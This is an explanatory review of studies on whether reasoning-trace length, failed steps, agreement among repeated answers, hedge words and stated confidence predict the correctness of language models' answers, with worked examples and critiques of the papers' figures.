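By Zhai and colleagues' figures, a developer who flagged every trace longer than 2,500 words would flag between 10% and 20% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, and only about half of those would have correct answers. The same rule would flag about 40% of Qwen3's traces, and about 75% of those would have correct answers.

A change in training can cause the same problem within one model family. Devic and colleagues report trace lengths on TriviaQA for the two models they trained themselves. For the model trained with GRPO, the median trace for a wrong answer was 836 characters. For the model trained without the length division, the median trace for a right answer was 921 characters, so a cut-off at 836 would flag more than half of its right answers. Yet length ranked the second model's answers better, with an AUROC of 0.683 against 0.643 for the first.

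If training for brevity halved every trace, length would still rank answers by how likely they are to be correct, but the old cut-off for flagging long traces would miss many errors. If it shortened traces on hard questions more than on easy ones, the ranking would also become less reliable. Zhai and colleagues prove, for a simplified model of reasoning, that a reward based only on correctness always favours continuing, because another attempt can only raise the chance of success. Developers who want short traces therefore have to add an incentive for brevity, and its strength affects what counts as a long trace.

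A token cap can make a length cut-off useless. If the developer flags traces over 10,000 tokens but caps output at 8,000, no trace can trigger the flag. Runs that would have gone further stop at 8,000 tokens, with no answer or with one the software forced. Caps can also make length look more predictive in a study than it is. If researchers mark unfinished runs as wrong, the longest traces are wrong by definition. Braun and colleagues left out truncated responses and still found an AUROC of 0.686, so the signal doesn't depend on this artefact. Zhai and colleagues' data are less clear, since they state a cap of 8,192 tokens but the longest tenth of Qwen3's traces averages 8,898 words. A forced thinking budget that makes every trace equally long would leave no length signal.

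### Hard questions and poor attempts

A long trace can mean that the question is hard or that this particular attempt is going badly. Differences in difficulty alone can produce a strong correlation between length and correctness. In an invented example, a model attempts an easy question ten times, writing 1,000 tokens each time, and gets nine right. It attempts a hard question ten times, writing 5,000 tokens each time, and gets three right. Across all twenty attempts, longer traces are less often correct, but length doesn't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

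The 20 attempts include 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which make 96 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the shorter trace in 63 pairs, the longer trace in 3, and a trace of equal length in 30. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (63 + 15)/96, or about 0.81. Within either question it is 0.5, because all attempts at the same question have traces of the same length.

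That 0.81 is useful for deciding which answers to check across many different questions, since hard questions do need more checking, but it doesn't help in choosing between two attempts at the same question. The high figures on MATH-500 combine the effect of question difficulty with differences between attempts at the same question, because the problems vary widely in difficulty.

Devic and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by grouping 10,000 mathematics questions into levels assigned by GPT-4o. Length still predicted correctness better than chance at every level, though less well on the hardest questions. This controls for difficulty only partly, because questions within a level can still differ in difficulty. Zhai and colleagues used MATH-500's difficulty levels for a similar purpose. Keeping only the DeepSeek-R1 traces that were no longer than the median for their level raised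 accuracy from 79.8% to 87.6%, but discarded about half of the answers.

Comparing attempts at the same question is a better test of whether length is related to correctness. *ShorterBetter* (2025) compares ten attempts at each of 150 mathematics problems, leaving out problems that the model always or never solved. Wrong attempts averaged 5,541 more tokens than correct ones for a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 5,910 more for one with 7 billion.

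Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, tested a wider range of models and also found that shorter attempts were more often correct in most of them. They collected 16 attempts per question from ten reasoning models, on 300 competition mathematics questions and the 198 in GPQA-Diamond. They subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness, so that each trace was compared only with other attempts at the same question. The pattern was clearest on hard mathematics. On easy questions the results were mixed, and for some DeepSeek models longer traces were occasionally more accurate.

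### The failed-step fraction

A page of careful checking and a page of dead ends have the same length. Feng and colleagues devised a measure that counts only the dead ends. They gave each trace to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking turned off, and asked it to rewrite the reasoning as a graph in Graphviz, a text format for diagrams. Each node in the graph is a step, and the arrows show which step leads to which. Claude also marked every node that belonged to a failed attempt. The failed-step fraction is then

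$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed nodes}}{\text{number of all nodes}}.$$

Suppose the puzzle is to find a two-digit number whose digits add up to 9 and which is 27 more than its reverse. One invented trace has six steps: noting the conditions, trying 81, trying 72, switching from guessing to algebra to find that the digits differ by 3, getting 63, and checking that 63 − 36 = 27. The two guesses are failed steps, so the fraction of failed steps is 2/6, or 0.33. A second trace has ten steps, starting with the algebra and then checking 63 in several ways. None of its steps fail, so its fraction is 0 even though it is longer.

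In a third trace, the model subtracts the wrong way round, gets 36 in four steps and stops. The trace's fraction is also 0, even though the answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues stress that a failed node is one on a path the model abandons, which isn't the same as an incorrect step. The measure therefore can't detect a mistake that the model never backtracks from.

The failed-step fraction predicted correctness more consistently than length did. Among attempts at the same question, a lower fraction went with right answers for all ten models on both sets of questions. The share of text spent on checking was less dependable, since more checking usually went with lower accuracy but went with higher accuracy for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics.

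Feng and colleagues then generated 64 answers to each problem and selected the one with the lowest failed-step fraction. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, accuracy was roughly 5 to 13% higher than with a random choice. Selecting the shortest trace usually helped less, and it did not help gpt-oss-120B. These results show that the failed-step fraction can rank attempts. Feng and colleagues describe them as causal evidence, but selection doesn't change any trace, so they don't show that failed steps cause errors.

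Their editing experiment is closer to a causal test. They took traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut them off just before or just after a failed branch, and had the model continue eight times. With the first failed branch left in, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer 20.9% of the time, against 29.4% with it removed. For the last failed branch, the figures were 9.7% and 23.8%. Some failed branches apparently make later reasoning worse, which would explain why counting them works better than counting characters. But they edited only traces that had gone wrong, so harmful branches were probably over-represented. In a successful trace, a failed branch may have usefully ruled something out.

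The failed-step fraction is harder to measure than length because it needs the raw trace and a second model to read it. It would be meaningless if computed from a thought summary that leaves out abandoned attempts. It also hasn't been tested entirely passively on mathematics, because the prompt told models to solve the problem "efficiently and clearly" and to reason step by step. The correlation also held on GPQA-Diamond, where the prompt gave no such instruction.

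### Agreement among repeated answers

A user who samples several answers to one question can also ignore the traces and take the most common answer, a method usually called self-consistency. It relies on wrong answers being scattered, so that they rarely outvote the right one. The title of Althoubi's paper refers to evidence that reasoning makes wrong answers less scattered.

The study measures this with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the same problem are identical. If n attempts are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

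$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

If three of five wrong answers are 12 and the other two are 15, C is (6 + 2)/20, or 0.4. If all five are 12, C is 1.

Turning thinking on in Qwen3 raised the average index in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five benchmarks. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model's index rose from 0.379 to 0.509, while the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in size or training data can't explain the change. Thinking also leaves fewer, harder problems unsolved, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

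Voting still helped, however. On MATH-500, going from one attempt to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and ordinary models. Thinking also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%. But because the remaining errors were more uniform, eight identical answers are weaker evidence of correctness than they would be if the errors were scattered.

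Althoubi weighted votes by trace length, hedging, token probabilities and other confidence signals, in 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. None was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. Feng and colleagues compared their selected answers with a random choice, which is easier to beat than a majority vote, so their gains don't contradict this result.

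## Correlations between words of doubt and correctness

A trace's wording may help predict errors that its length does not. Several studies count expressions such as "maybe" and "stuck" and test whether wrong answers are more common after them. They usually are, but most traces that lead to right answers also contain words of doubt. A trace with no such words is more informative than a trace with a few.

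### How SELFDOUBT scores a trace

SELFDOUBT, which Pandey and colleagues published in April 2026, calculates a confidence score from one reasoning trace and one stated confidence. It uses separate word lists for each model because the wording of doubt differs between models.

To start the lists, the researchers asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when they are unsure and 50 that they use when testing an answer. They kept a word if at least three of the models each included it in at least three of their five lists. They then used an embedding model, which gives phrases with similar meanings similar vectors, to find the ten most typical words of each kind. The hedges included "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the checking words included "check", "verifying" and "prove".

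The researchers then collected 90 traces from each model, without needing to know which answers were right. They took every phrase of one to three words that occurred in at least nine of the traces and compared its vector g with the average vectors of the checking words and the hedges:

$$\Delta(g) = \cos(g, c_{\text{check}}) - \cos(g, c_{\text{hedge}})$$

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is higher for phrases with closer meanings. Pandey and colleagues put phrases with a Δ well above zero on the model's list of checking phrases, put those with a Δ well below zero on its list of hedges, and discard the rest. They chose the cut-offs for each model by inspecting the values of Δ, although they describe the process as free of manual curation. The choice matters most when the hedge count is used alone, in which case scaling the cut-offs from half to one and a half times their chosen values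 changed the AUROC by up to 0.126.

To score a new trace, a program counts the hedges h and the checking phrases v and calculates the hedge-to-verify ratio:

$$r = \frac{h}{v+1}$$

Adding one avoids division by zero when there are no checks. The reasoning behind the ratio is that doubt matters less if the model went on to check its work. The program then combines the ratio with the stated confidence V, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each from the 90 traces:

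$$s = \frac{\mu_r - r}{\sigma_r} + \frac{V - \mu_V}{\sigma_V}$$

Dividing by the standard deviations puts the two quantities on the same scale. (The paper's pseudocode seems to have a sign error in the first term. It would shift every score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged but makes zero the wrong threshold.)

In a hypothetical example, a trace has six hedges and two checks, so r is 6/3, or 2. The model's average ratio is 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the first term is −1.25. The model states 90% confidence, against an average of 85% and a standard deviation of 10 points, which adds 0.5. The total of −0.75 is below the default threshold of zero, so the system defers to a person or another check, even though the model reported above-average confidence.

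If the same trace had six checking phrases, r would fall to 0.86, the score would rise to about 0.68, and the system would accept the answer. The program counts "let me check" whether or not a check follows, so a model that picked up the phrase as a habit could score higher without giving better answers. Pandey and colleagues say they have not tested how well the method withstands such changes in style.

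### Traces without hedges

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro (exam questions with ten options) and BBH (a varied set of reasoning puzzles). Of the 5,455 answers, 1,384 had traces with no hedges, and 96.1% of those answers were right. A rule that accepts only these answers covers 25.4% of the total.

| Model | Text analysed | Traces without hedges | Coverage | Accuracy |
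|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 31 | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 77 | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 233 | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 205 | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 425 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 406 | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 7 | 0.9% | 57.1% |

The models were right about 80% of the time overall. Hedges appeared in the traces of roughly 95% of the wrong answers, but also in those of about 70% of the right ones. A trace without hedges is therefore good evidence that the answer is right. A trace with hedges is much weaker evidence of an error, since by the paper's figures about three-quarters of the answers with hedges in their traces were still right.

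Coverage varies so much between models that the average doesn't describe any one of them well. The rule would accept more than half of Claude's answers and almost none of Gemini's. Three of the models supplied only thought summaries, and these account for 838 of the 1,384 cases. Accuracy was 96.0% for the four models with full traces, so the result doesn't depend on the summaries, but coverage for those four was only 17.7%. A summariser may remove hedges, so changing the summariser could change which answers the rule accepts, even if the model stays the same.

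Pandey and colleagues also give a corrected accuracy of 99.4%. One annotator re-examined the 54 answers marked wrong and attributed 30 to faulty answer keys or grading, such as rejecting "false" because the key said "False". The annotator judged another 16 questions ambiguous and the remaining 8 answers to be errors. This check could only raise the figure, because it didn't look for mistakes among the 1,330 answers marked right. It also didn't cover traces with hedges. If bad keys and ambiguous questions were equally common there, correcting for them would raise the accuracy of hedged traces by about three points too. The uncorrected 96.1%, which the researchers treat as their main result, is the better figure to use.

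A model's reasoning may also contain no words of doubt simply because the question is easy. In that case, their absence would not help anyone choose between two answers to the same question.

### Semantic entropy and other comparisons

Pandey and colleagues compared SELFDOUBT with semantic entropy, the version of repeated sampling that groups answers by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the method. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, as "Paris" and "It's Paris" do. If p(c) is the probability of group c, semantic entropy is

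$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c).$$

A higher SE means more disagreement among the sampled answers, and so less confidence. SE is 0 when all ten answers agree, and about 0.61 when seven agree on one answer and three on another, using natural logarithms and each group's share of the samples as its probability.

The table gives the mean AUROC over the 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Runs of the model per question |
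|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT | 0.790 | 1 |
| Trace length plus stated confidence | 0.775 | 1 |
| Hedge-to-verify ratio alone | 0.751 | 1 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 1 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.741 | 10 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 | 1 |

SELFDOUBT outperformed semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations, with about a tenth of the computation. The choice of benchmarks probably helped, because grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, is most useful when a model can phrase the same answer in many ways and adds little when the answer is a letter. Ten samples also give few distinct entropy values, so many questions tie, which pulls AUROC towards 0.5. The two methods were practically equal in accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage, at 0.899.

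SELFDOUBT's overall advantage over trace length plus stated confidence was not statistically significant: it did better in 12 combinations and worse in 9. With full traces it did better in 9 of 12, which was significant, but with summaries it did worse in 6 of 9. A developer who sees only summaries therefore has little reason to prefer hedge counts to length, which is much simpler to measure.

The ratio alone comes closest to passive reading, since the combined score also requires the model to state its confidence. Adding the stated confidence usually improved results, but it could worsen them when the stated confidence was poor. For Qwen3 4B on MMLU-Pro, the ratio alone had an AUROC of 0.802, while the combined score had 0.768.

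For practical use, Pandey and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The system accepts any answer whose trace has no hedges, then accepts the others if their score is at least zero. They switched off the first stage for Gemini because it had too few hedge-free traces. The rule accepted 71% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right, compared with about 80.5% of all answers. For every 100 questions, the rule sends 29 answers for further checking, of which about 12 are wrong and 17 right, and accepts about 7 wrong answers.

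### Which words signal doubt

Before SELFDOUBT, *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) studied full traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions came from Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which both models scored about 70%, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions on which both scored about 9%. The study used only open-ended questions from the exam, so its results extend beyond multiple choice.

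They first used a fixed list of hedges from research on human writing and measured the share of sentences that contained one. More hedging was weakly correlated with lower accuracy. On Omni-MATH, the correlation was −0.24 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.14 for Claude. On the harder exam, it was −0.10 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.04 for Claude, and Claude's was not statistically significant. The choice of words may partly explain why the correlations were weak. The list includes "should", "would" and "essentially", which often express no doubt in mathematics, and leaves out "maybe", "guess" and "stuck".

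The results were stronger when the researchers used the data to select the words. For each word, they divided the accuracy of traces containing it by the average accuracy for that model and benchmark. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1's traces containing "guess" were right about 30% of the time, compared with its average of 72.5%, a ratio of 0.42. For Claude the ratio was 0.80, and traces containing "guess" were still right about 55% of the time. The word was linked to a much larger drop in accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 than for Claude, which supports building a separate list of words for each model.

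No word expressing confidence was similarly useful. Only "so" correlated with higher accuracy in all four combinations of model and benchmark, which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues attribute to chance. Words such as "therefore" and "equation" correlated with correct answers on the exam mainly because the models did better on its mathematics questions.

Subject matter may also affect which words accompany errors. The 25 words that did so most consistently include "guess", "stuck" and "probably", but also "four", "positions", "combination" and "constraints", which look like the vocabulary of counting problems. Discrete mathematics was the weakest area for both models on Omni-MATH, so a program that flags such words could be detecting a difficult type of question rather than doubt.

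Even so, a crude rule predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues marked an answer as wrong if its trace contained any of the five words most strongly linked to errors. On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect prediction, the rule scored 0.305 on Omni-MATH and 0.215 on the exam, while a threshold on stated confidence scored 0.065 and 0.085. They chose the words based on results from these same two benchmarks, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on new questions.

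Researchers don't agree on what counts as doubt. Pandey and colleagues asked models to suggest checking words, and their filter removed one of the suggestions, "hmm", as noise. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, counts "hmm" and "wait" as hedges. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that, for one distilled model, "really stuck" has a strong negative association with confidence but "options hmm" has a positive one. *Stop Before You Fail* (2025) selects expressions for each model by how well they predict correctness. Unlike SELFDOUBT, this method requires traces with known outcomes.

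Counting words of doubt also doesn't separate the model's own doubt from doubt in the material it describes. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, had four models label what teachers were doing in classroom transcripts and briefly explain each label. Explanations of wrong labels contained more tentative words such as "might" and "could". For one wrong label, the model explained that the teacher was clarifying the idea that a measurement "might not be the whole volume because the object is floating". Ahtisham and colleagues read "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it is part of the idea being discussed in the classroom.

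Explanations of correct labels had more causal words such as "because", at 0.18 per 100 words against 0.12. The difference is statistically significant but of little practical use for a single label. For one type of label, correct explanations had a median length of about 22 words. At that length, 0.18 per 100 words amounts to one causal word in every 25 explanations. (The floating-object explanation contains "because" and was wrong.)

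Ahtisham and colleagues also trained a classifier on all the words in the explanations, and it correctly predicted whether a label was right or wrong for 81.1% of held-out labels. Much of what it learned was specific to the task. For example, when a model labelled a teacher's remark as "restating", which means repeating the student's words, the label was more likely to be right if the explanation contained "verbatim" and less likely if it contained "rephrase". Such words help predict whether a label is right, but they don't express doubt. The explanations were also justifications that the prompt asked for, not reasoning traces, so the study can't show how hedges relate to correctness when a model reasons freely.

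### Length and difficulty

Longer traces have more room for hedges, and trace length already predicts errors. SELFDOUBT's ratio doesn't fully remove this effect. If a trace doubles in length and goes from six hedges and two checks to twelve hedges and four checks, the ratio rises from 2 to 2.4. If a trace has no checks, the ratio equals the number of hedges.

Wang tested whether hedging still accompanies errors after controlling for length and difficulty. The test used traces from six open reasoning models working on H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. Wang measured hedges per 1,000 characters and fitted a regression with terms for correctness, trace length, the model and the individual puzzle. Wrong traces had 0.43 more hedges per 1,000 characters than right ones, or about four more in a trace of 10,000 characters.

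This is stronger evidence than a plain correlation, because it can't be explained by some puzzles being harder for every model, or by some models hedging more than others. But Wang's data include only one attempt by each model at each puzzle, so a puzzle that was unusually hard for one model could still have made that model both hedge and fail. Althoubi's voting experiment bears more directly on repeated attempts. In that experiment, giving less weight to answers with more hedging did not significantly improve on a plain majority vote.

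In Wang's other set of traces, from a relational reasoning task called Cortes, repetition was a clearer sign of error than hedging. The share of repeated five-word sequences was 7.4 percentage points higher in wrong traces than in correct ones. This figure is less certain because each model made only five to eight errors on Cortes, but a program that looked only for hedges could easily miss a model that was repeating itself.

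None of these studies shows that hedges reflect a model's internal uncertainty. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) found that the wording of traces often did not match three measures of internal confidence, and that the measures disagreed with one another. A hedge can still predict errors even if it matches none of these measures.

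### Hedging in final answers

Most people read only the final answer, where hedging seems to be a poor guide to correctness. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and one with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers then coded how much uncertainty each answer expressed.

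The models hedged in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones. A hedge was thus some evidence of an error, but a weak predictor (AUROC 0.56). When the key detail was removed from a question, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52.0% of the answers were wrong, up from 39.1% for complete questions. They hedged in 27.3% of these wrong answers, compared with 22.3% of wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 5.7% of attempted answers to the incomplete questions mentioned the missing detail or stated an assumption about it.

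This AUROC of 0.56 and the 0.751 for SELFDOUBT's ratio come from studies too different to show that models express doubts in their traces but leave them out of their answers. Sadi and colleagues told the models to be concise and set reasoning to its lowest level or turned it off, so the models had little or no reasoning in which to express doubt. They also sorted answers into only three levels of certainty, which produces many ties, whereas a trace may contain dozens of hedges. Even gpt-oss-120b, which appears in both studies, answered different kinds of question under different settings.

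There are still reasons to expect the trace and the final answer to differ. A one-sentence answer has little room for hedging, and training may discourage it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) discusses the argument that models trained on human feedback sound decisive partly because users prefer decisive answers. If the people giving feedback see only the answer, this preference would affect the trace less directly.

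### Doubt that the answer leaves out

In one clear case, the ladder problem in *AbstentionBench*, the model wrote in its trace that information was missing and then answered without a caveat. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to compare each response's trace with its answer.

Two of the studies compare words in a trace with the confidence figure in the answer that follows. On the same responses, the five-word rule of Vanhoyweghen and colleagues predicted errors better than stated confidence did. In the SELFDOUBT tests, adding the hedge-to-verify ratio to stated confidence raised the mean AUROC from 0.745 to 0.790. The traces therefore held some information about correctness that the stated figures lacked. Some of this information may concern the difficulty or subject of the question. The stated figures were also percentages given on request, not the wording a user would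 normally see.

A direct test would score hedging in the reasoning trace and in the answer on the same scale, using full traces and a prompt that doesn't mention confidence. The important cases are answers with no hedge. Suppose there are 100 of these, and 40 have traces with doubts the model never resolved. If 20 of those 40 are wrong but only 6 of the other 60 are, the traces contain a warning that the answers omit. If about a quarter of each group is wrong, the doubts are part of how the model works through a problem, and leaving them out of the answer does no harm.

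The test has to separate resolved doubts from unresolved ones. If a model writes "maybe 12" and then checks the sum and confirms it, it has good reason to answer "12" without a hedge. Word counts can't make this distinction reliably, so the researchers would need people or a second model to read the traces without knowing which answers were right. They should also run each question several times, to check whether unresolved doubts predict which answers to the same question are wrong, and not only which questions are hard.

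Some errors come with no sign of doubt in either the trace or the stated confidence. Pandey and colleagues found eight genuine errors among hedge-free traces, and the models' average stated confidence on those eight was 97.8%. Three of the errors were on bracket-matching puzzles, where the model had added an extra bracket at the start. A program that checks whether brackets match would catch that mistake without reading the trace.

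## Experiments on the confidence models state after reasoning

A developer can let a model reason as it likes and then ask how sure it is, instead of counting hedges. Reasoning models usually answer that question more accurately than ordinary models, which suggests that reasoning helps them judge their own answers. Researchers disagree about whether more reasoning helps further, because some studies found that models became surer of wrong answers as they reasoned for longer.

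### Reasoning models compared with ordinary models

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six open reasoning models from early 2025 with ordinary models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA test factual recall with open-ended questions. The other four datasets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two multiple-choice exams, SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro.

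The researchers prompted every model to reason step by step, assess its confidence by reviewing its thinking, and pick one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The reasoning was therefore not completely free. Three of the reasoning models rarely assessed their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence after the reasoning to start the assessment.

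Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better than its ordinary counterpart on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their tables support 32, because one reasoning model had a slightly higher ECE than its counterpart on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094). The main results for the reasoning models QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on are also identical to three decimal places on all six datasets. One set is probably a copying error, which would leave five models with independent results, but the overall pattern would hold without either set.

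The recall questions are the most informative because reasoning improves accuracy only a little on them, so better calibration can't simply come from answering more questions correctly. The table shows two of the model families.

| Model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (ordinary) | 71.8% | 0.129 | 0.769 | 51.7% | 0.297 | 0.720 |
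| R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| GLM-4 (ordinary) | 81.4% | 0.084 | 0.675 | 64.0% | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 82.4% | 0.029 | 0.777 | 57.0% | 0.209 | 0.721 |

On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was seven points less accurate than GLM-4, but it was better calibrated and its confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 chose one of the two highest confidence labels for more than 80% of its answers. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of labels, though it rarely went below 55%.

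Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in their training as well as in how they answer. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because it uses the same weights with thinking on or off. In a test separate from QwQ's main results, turning thinking on lowered Qwen3's ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. AUROC rose by about 0.11 on both, while accuracy rose by only 2.5 and 0.6 points, respectively. This is good evidence that the thinking itself improves stated confidence.

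The size of the benefit depends on how the question about confidence is worded. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability instead of a label, three of the four reasoning models they tested had no ECE advantage over their ordinary counterparts on NonambigQA. GLM-Z1's ECE, for example, was 0.306, against 0.217 for GLM-4. All four still had a higher AUROC than their counterparts on both recall datasets, which means they separated right answers from wrong ones better even though the probabilities they stated were too high.

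The method of choosing tokens also affected the result. In the main runs, the software always picked the most likely token. When it sampled tokens at random, as developers often recommend for reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen still had a lower ECE than Qwen2.5, but its AUROC fell just below Qwen2.5's.

Prescribing steps did not give ordinary models the same benefit. Yoon and colleagues told these models to split their reasoning into four steps and rate their confidence after each. On TriviaQA, this lowered ECE by 0.015 to 0.032 in three of the four models but also lowered AUROC in three of the four.

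### Confidence as the trace unfolds

Yoon and colleagues also measured how confidence changes within a trace. They stopped each trace at every tenth of its length and had the model give its answer and confidence without reasoning further. They used the two recall datasets because accuracy on them stays fairly stable wherever the trace is stopped.

In one trace, R1-Distill-Qwen works out which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It gives the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point, but its confidence rises when it identifies him as the council's creator, falls when it considers Pericles, and recovers when it rules Pericles out.

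Across many questions, the reasoning models' calibration improved steadily from the start of the trace to the end, except for Qwen3's ECE. For R1-Distill-Qwen on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.150 with no trace to 0.042 with a full one, and AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.782, while accuracy rose by only three points. The ordinary models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were lowest before they had written any reasoning.

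These results concern the position within a trace, so they don't mean that a longer trace deserves more trust than a shorter one. Across questions, longer traces are usually associated with wrong answers. A model may become better at judging its answer as it works on a hard question and still be less likely to get it right than an easier one.

### Removing hedges and alternatives

To find out which parts of the trace matter, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill-Qwen's traces. One version removed the hedges, and another removed backtracking and any alternatives to the final answer. A third left out the confidence assessment that the researchers had forced the model to make. R1-Distill-Qwen then gave an answer and a confidence based on the edited trace.

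| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the confidence assessment | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

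The confidence assessment made little difference, so most of the benefit came from reasoning about the question. Removing hedges made the model overconfident, but its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better. On TriviaQA, the model then stated either 95% or 65% almost every time, and its answers at 95% were generally right while those at 65% were not.

Removing alternatives and backtracking hurt calibration the most, but this edit changes several things at once. In one printed example, R1-Distill-Qwen is asked which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. The original trace considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway before settling on Denmark. The edited trace is a few short sentences without hedges, all pointing to Denmark. The shorter length, the more assertive tone and the lack of alternatives could each raise the model's confidence. Cutting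 the same amount of other text would have helped to separate these effects, but Yoon and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

They also tried adding this kind of reasoning to three ordinary models by showing them three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces to imitate. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, the same as GLM-Z1's, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796. The other two models improved less, but all three improved on every calibration measure for both datasets.

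The choice of baseline makes these gains look somewhat larger. The researchers asked for the answer and the confidence in separate turns, and the ordinary models mostly did worse that way than with the original single prompt. Qwen2.5's AUROC on NonambigQA rose from 0.658 to 0.696 with the examples, but it had been 0.720 with the single prompt. Most of the other gains hold against either baseline, so there is a case for prescribing that ordinary models reason in a style that considers alternatives, as reasoning models already do.

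### Making the same model think for longer

Yoon and colleagues tested whether calibration that improves as a trace unfolds would improve further if the trace were extended. They added "Wait," to the end of finished traces and had the models continue. Calibration did not reliably improve, and they conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity.

In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, all released between December 2024 and February 2025. They varied the amount of thinking through the models' own settings and asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100. On three harder datasets, the models usually stated confidence above 85%, which was often far too high.

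Calibration depended heavily on how hard the questions were. All four models scored above 90% on two older exam datasets, where high confidence was mostly justified. They scored below 40% and were badly calibrated on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI's GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once. A model that always gave 90% as its confidence would produce much the same pattern.

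Mei and colleagues tested low, medium and high levels of thinking only on Claude and o3-mini. The results were mixed, although they write in their abstract that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Averaged over the datasets, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high thinking raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, which needs several unstated steps of inference, little changed. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more.

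All of these results could arise if longer thinking raises a model's confidence by the same amount regardless of how much it improves accuracy. Suppose average confidence rises from 85% to 90% on every kind of question. If accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 20 points to 15. If accuracy rises only from 35% to 36%, the gap grows from 50 points to 54.

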